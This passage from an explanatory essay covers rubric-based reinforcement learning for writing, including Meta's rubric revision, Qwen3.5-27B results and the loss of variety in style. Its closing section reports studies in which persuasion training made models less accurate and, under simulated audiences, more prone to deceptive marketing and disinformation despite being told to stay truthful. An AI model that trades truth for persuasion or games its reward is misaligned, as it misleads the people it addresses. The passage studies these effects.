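Meta's remedy is to revise the instructions from which a model writes the rubrics. A second model sees the current instructions, the examples on which they fail, and the gap they produce:

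gap = average score of the expert texts − average score of the model's texts

It then proposes a revision that should widen the gap. In a trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the gap became positive at the fourth of seven revisions. On papers not used in the process, the human sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics reward economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

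Li and colleagues have some evidence that rubrics that separate human from machine writing also measure quality, rather than only detecting who wrote the text. Well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37. Still, even the poorly written papers scored higher than GPT-5.6, so the rubrics may have some bias towards human style.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with rewards based on the rubrics, using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round, they wrote a second set of rubrics aimed at the remaining faults and trained on both sets. They kept a third set for testing. The table shows GPT-5.6's scores, scaled so that the human originals receive 10.

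| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no further training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the policy's score on the first rubrics, but the policy became much worse on the second and did not improve on the third. The second round reversed the decline and improved the score on the third rubrics, which training had never used. Meta ranks the writers by their lowest score, which puts its model first with 9.6 against 9.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the third rubrics alone the two are level, which is still a strong result for a 27B model, especially since those rubrics targeted its remaining faults.

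In the story-writing experiment, the policy continued books from where the text broke off. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. This test used the same rubrics as the training, and there was only one round. In the paper-writing experiment, a comparable test would have shown the improvement from 8.1 to 11.0 and missed the fall to 7.0.

Training on Wikipedia articles raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Meta suspects that the policy or its judge was too weak. The task may also explain the result, because the policy sees only the article's title and a section heading. It has to know the facts already, and rewards for good prose can't supply them. Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, scored 2.9.

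The human evidence is two blind comparisons between the trained model and the original Qwen model. Researchers judging replacement sections for their own papers preferred the trained model's 16 to 2, and they preferred its stories 19 to 1. Results this lopsided are unlikely to be chance, so the small samples matter less than the choice of raters. The raters in both comparisons had developed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. Neither test compared the model's writing with the human original. Authors would recognise their own sections, but independent readers could compare a story's real continuation with the model's without knowing which was which. That would test Weston's claim more directly, because matching an expert is a much higher standard than beating the original 27B model.

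### New mannerisms and loss of variety

Training can replace one set of mannerisms with another. Li and colleagues measured the surface style of the stories. In the last column, they multiplied the rubric reward by a program's score for how closely features such as sentence length and punctuation match the human text.

| Feature | Human | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
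| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Rubric training doubled the length of the sentences, from shorter than the author's to much longer. The program largely corrected this without changing the rubric score, although a reader would probably notice the difference between sentences of 20 and 27 words. The program works here because sentence length, unlike quality, is easy to check, but it can't check whether a long sentence is in the right place.

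Other rewards affected style less. Gurung and Lapata found that 33.2% of the words in a chapter were distinct when the trained policy planned it, compared with 32.7% when the model wrote without a plan and 23.7% with their fine-tuned model. The reward may have had little effect on style because it trained only the planner and left the model that writes the prose unchanged.

These figures describe variety within a single text. A model could vary its sentences and still tell nearly the same story every time. GRPO doesn't prevent this, because it scores each response for quality and gives no credit for differing from the others. Ye and Benton saw this collapse when they trained for longer on the expert's scores. They decided when to stop the run by how far the collapse had gone, so their 39-point gain is the most they could get before the loss of variety became too severe. A judge or human rater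 can't detect this problem from a single story, so researchers would have to ask a model for many stories from one prompt and compare them.

### Persuasion, where the outcome can be measured

Persuasive writing, unlike a story, has a result that researchers can measure. They can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and use the change as a score. If open-ended writing were hard to train mainly because it lacks an objective measure, persuasion should be one of the safer tasks to train.

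The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), in which nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. One method used a reward model to pick, at each turn, whichever of several candidate replies it predicted would be most persuasive. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than tailoring the message to the person or using a larger model.

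Hackenburg and colleagues also checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This may be because the most persuasive conversations were dense with information. A model that makes many specific claims in a short time will get more of them wrong, and a listener who can't check them may be impressed anyway. Accuracy could therefore fall even if false claims were no more convincing than true ones.

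In *Moloch's Bargain*, also from 2025, El and Zou trained models on the reactions of simulated audiences. Language models simulated customers, voters and social media users, and chose between competing messages. The models that wrote the messages then learned from the winning ones.

| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
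| Election campaigns | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so the largest may reflect a low starting point, and simulated voters may be easier to mislead than real ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select replies, and El and Zou fine-tuned their models on winning messages, so neither study used GRPO. But reinforcement learning with the same scores would favour the same messages, probably more strongly.

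Persuasive writing has most of the properties that Wei wants in a checkable task, because a change of opinion is objective and simulated audiences make it quick and cheap to measure. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the writer's claims are true. A true claim and a false one earn the same reward if they change the audience's opinion equally, and the false one is often easier to produce because the writer doesn't have to find evidence for it. Honesty would affect the reward only if the audience could recognise a falsehood and thought less of the writer for it.

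A developer could penalize false claims in the reward, as Baichuan did for medical advice. That would require a reliable fact-checker for politics, where many misleading statements are literally true. The penalty would probably also make the model somewhat less persuasive, which a campaign trying to win votes may not accept.
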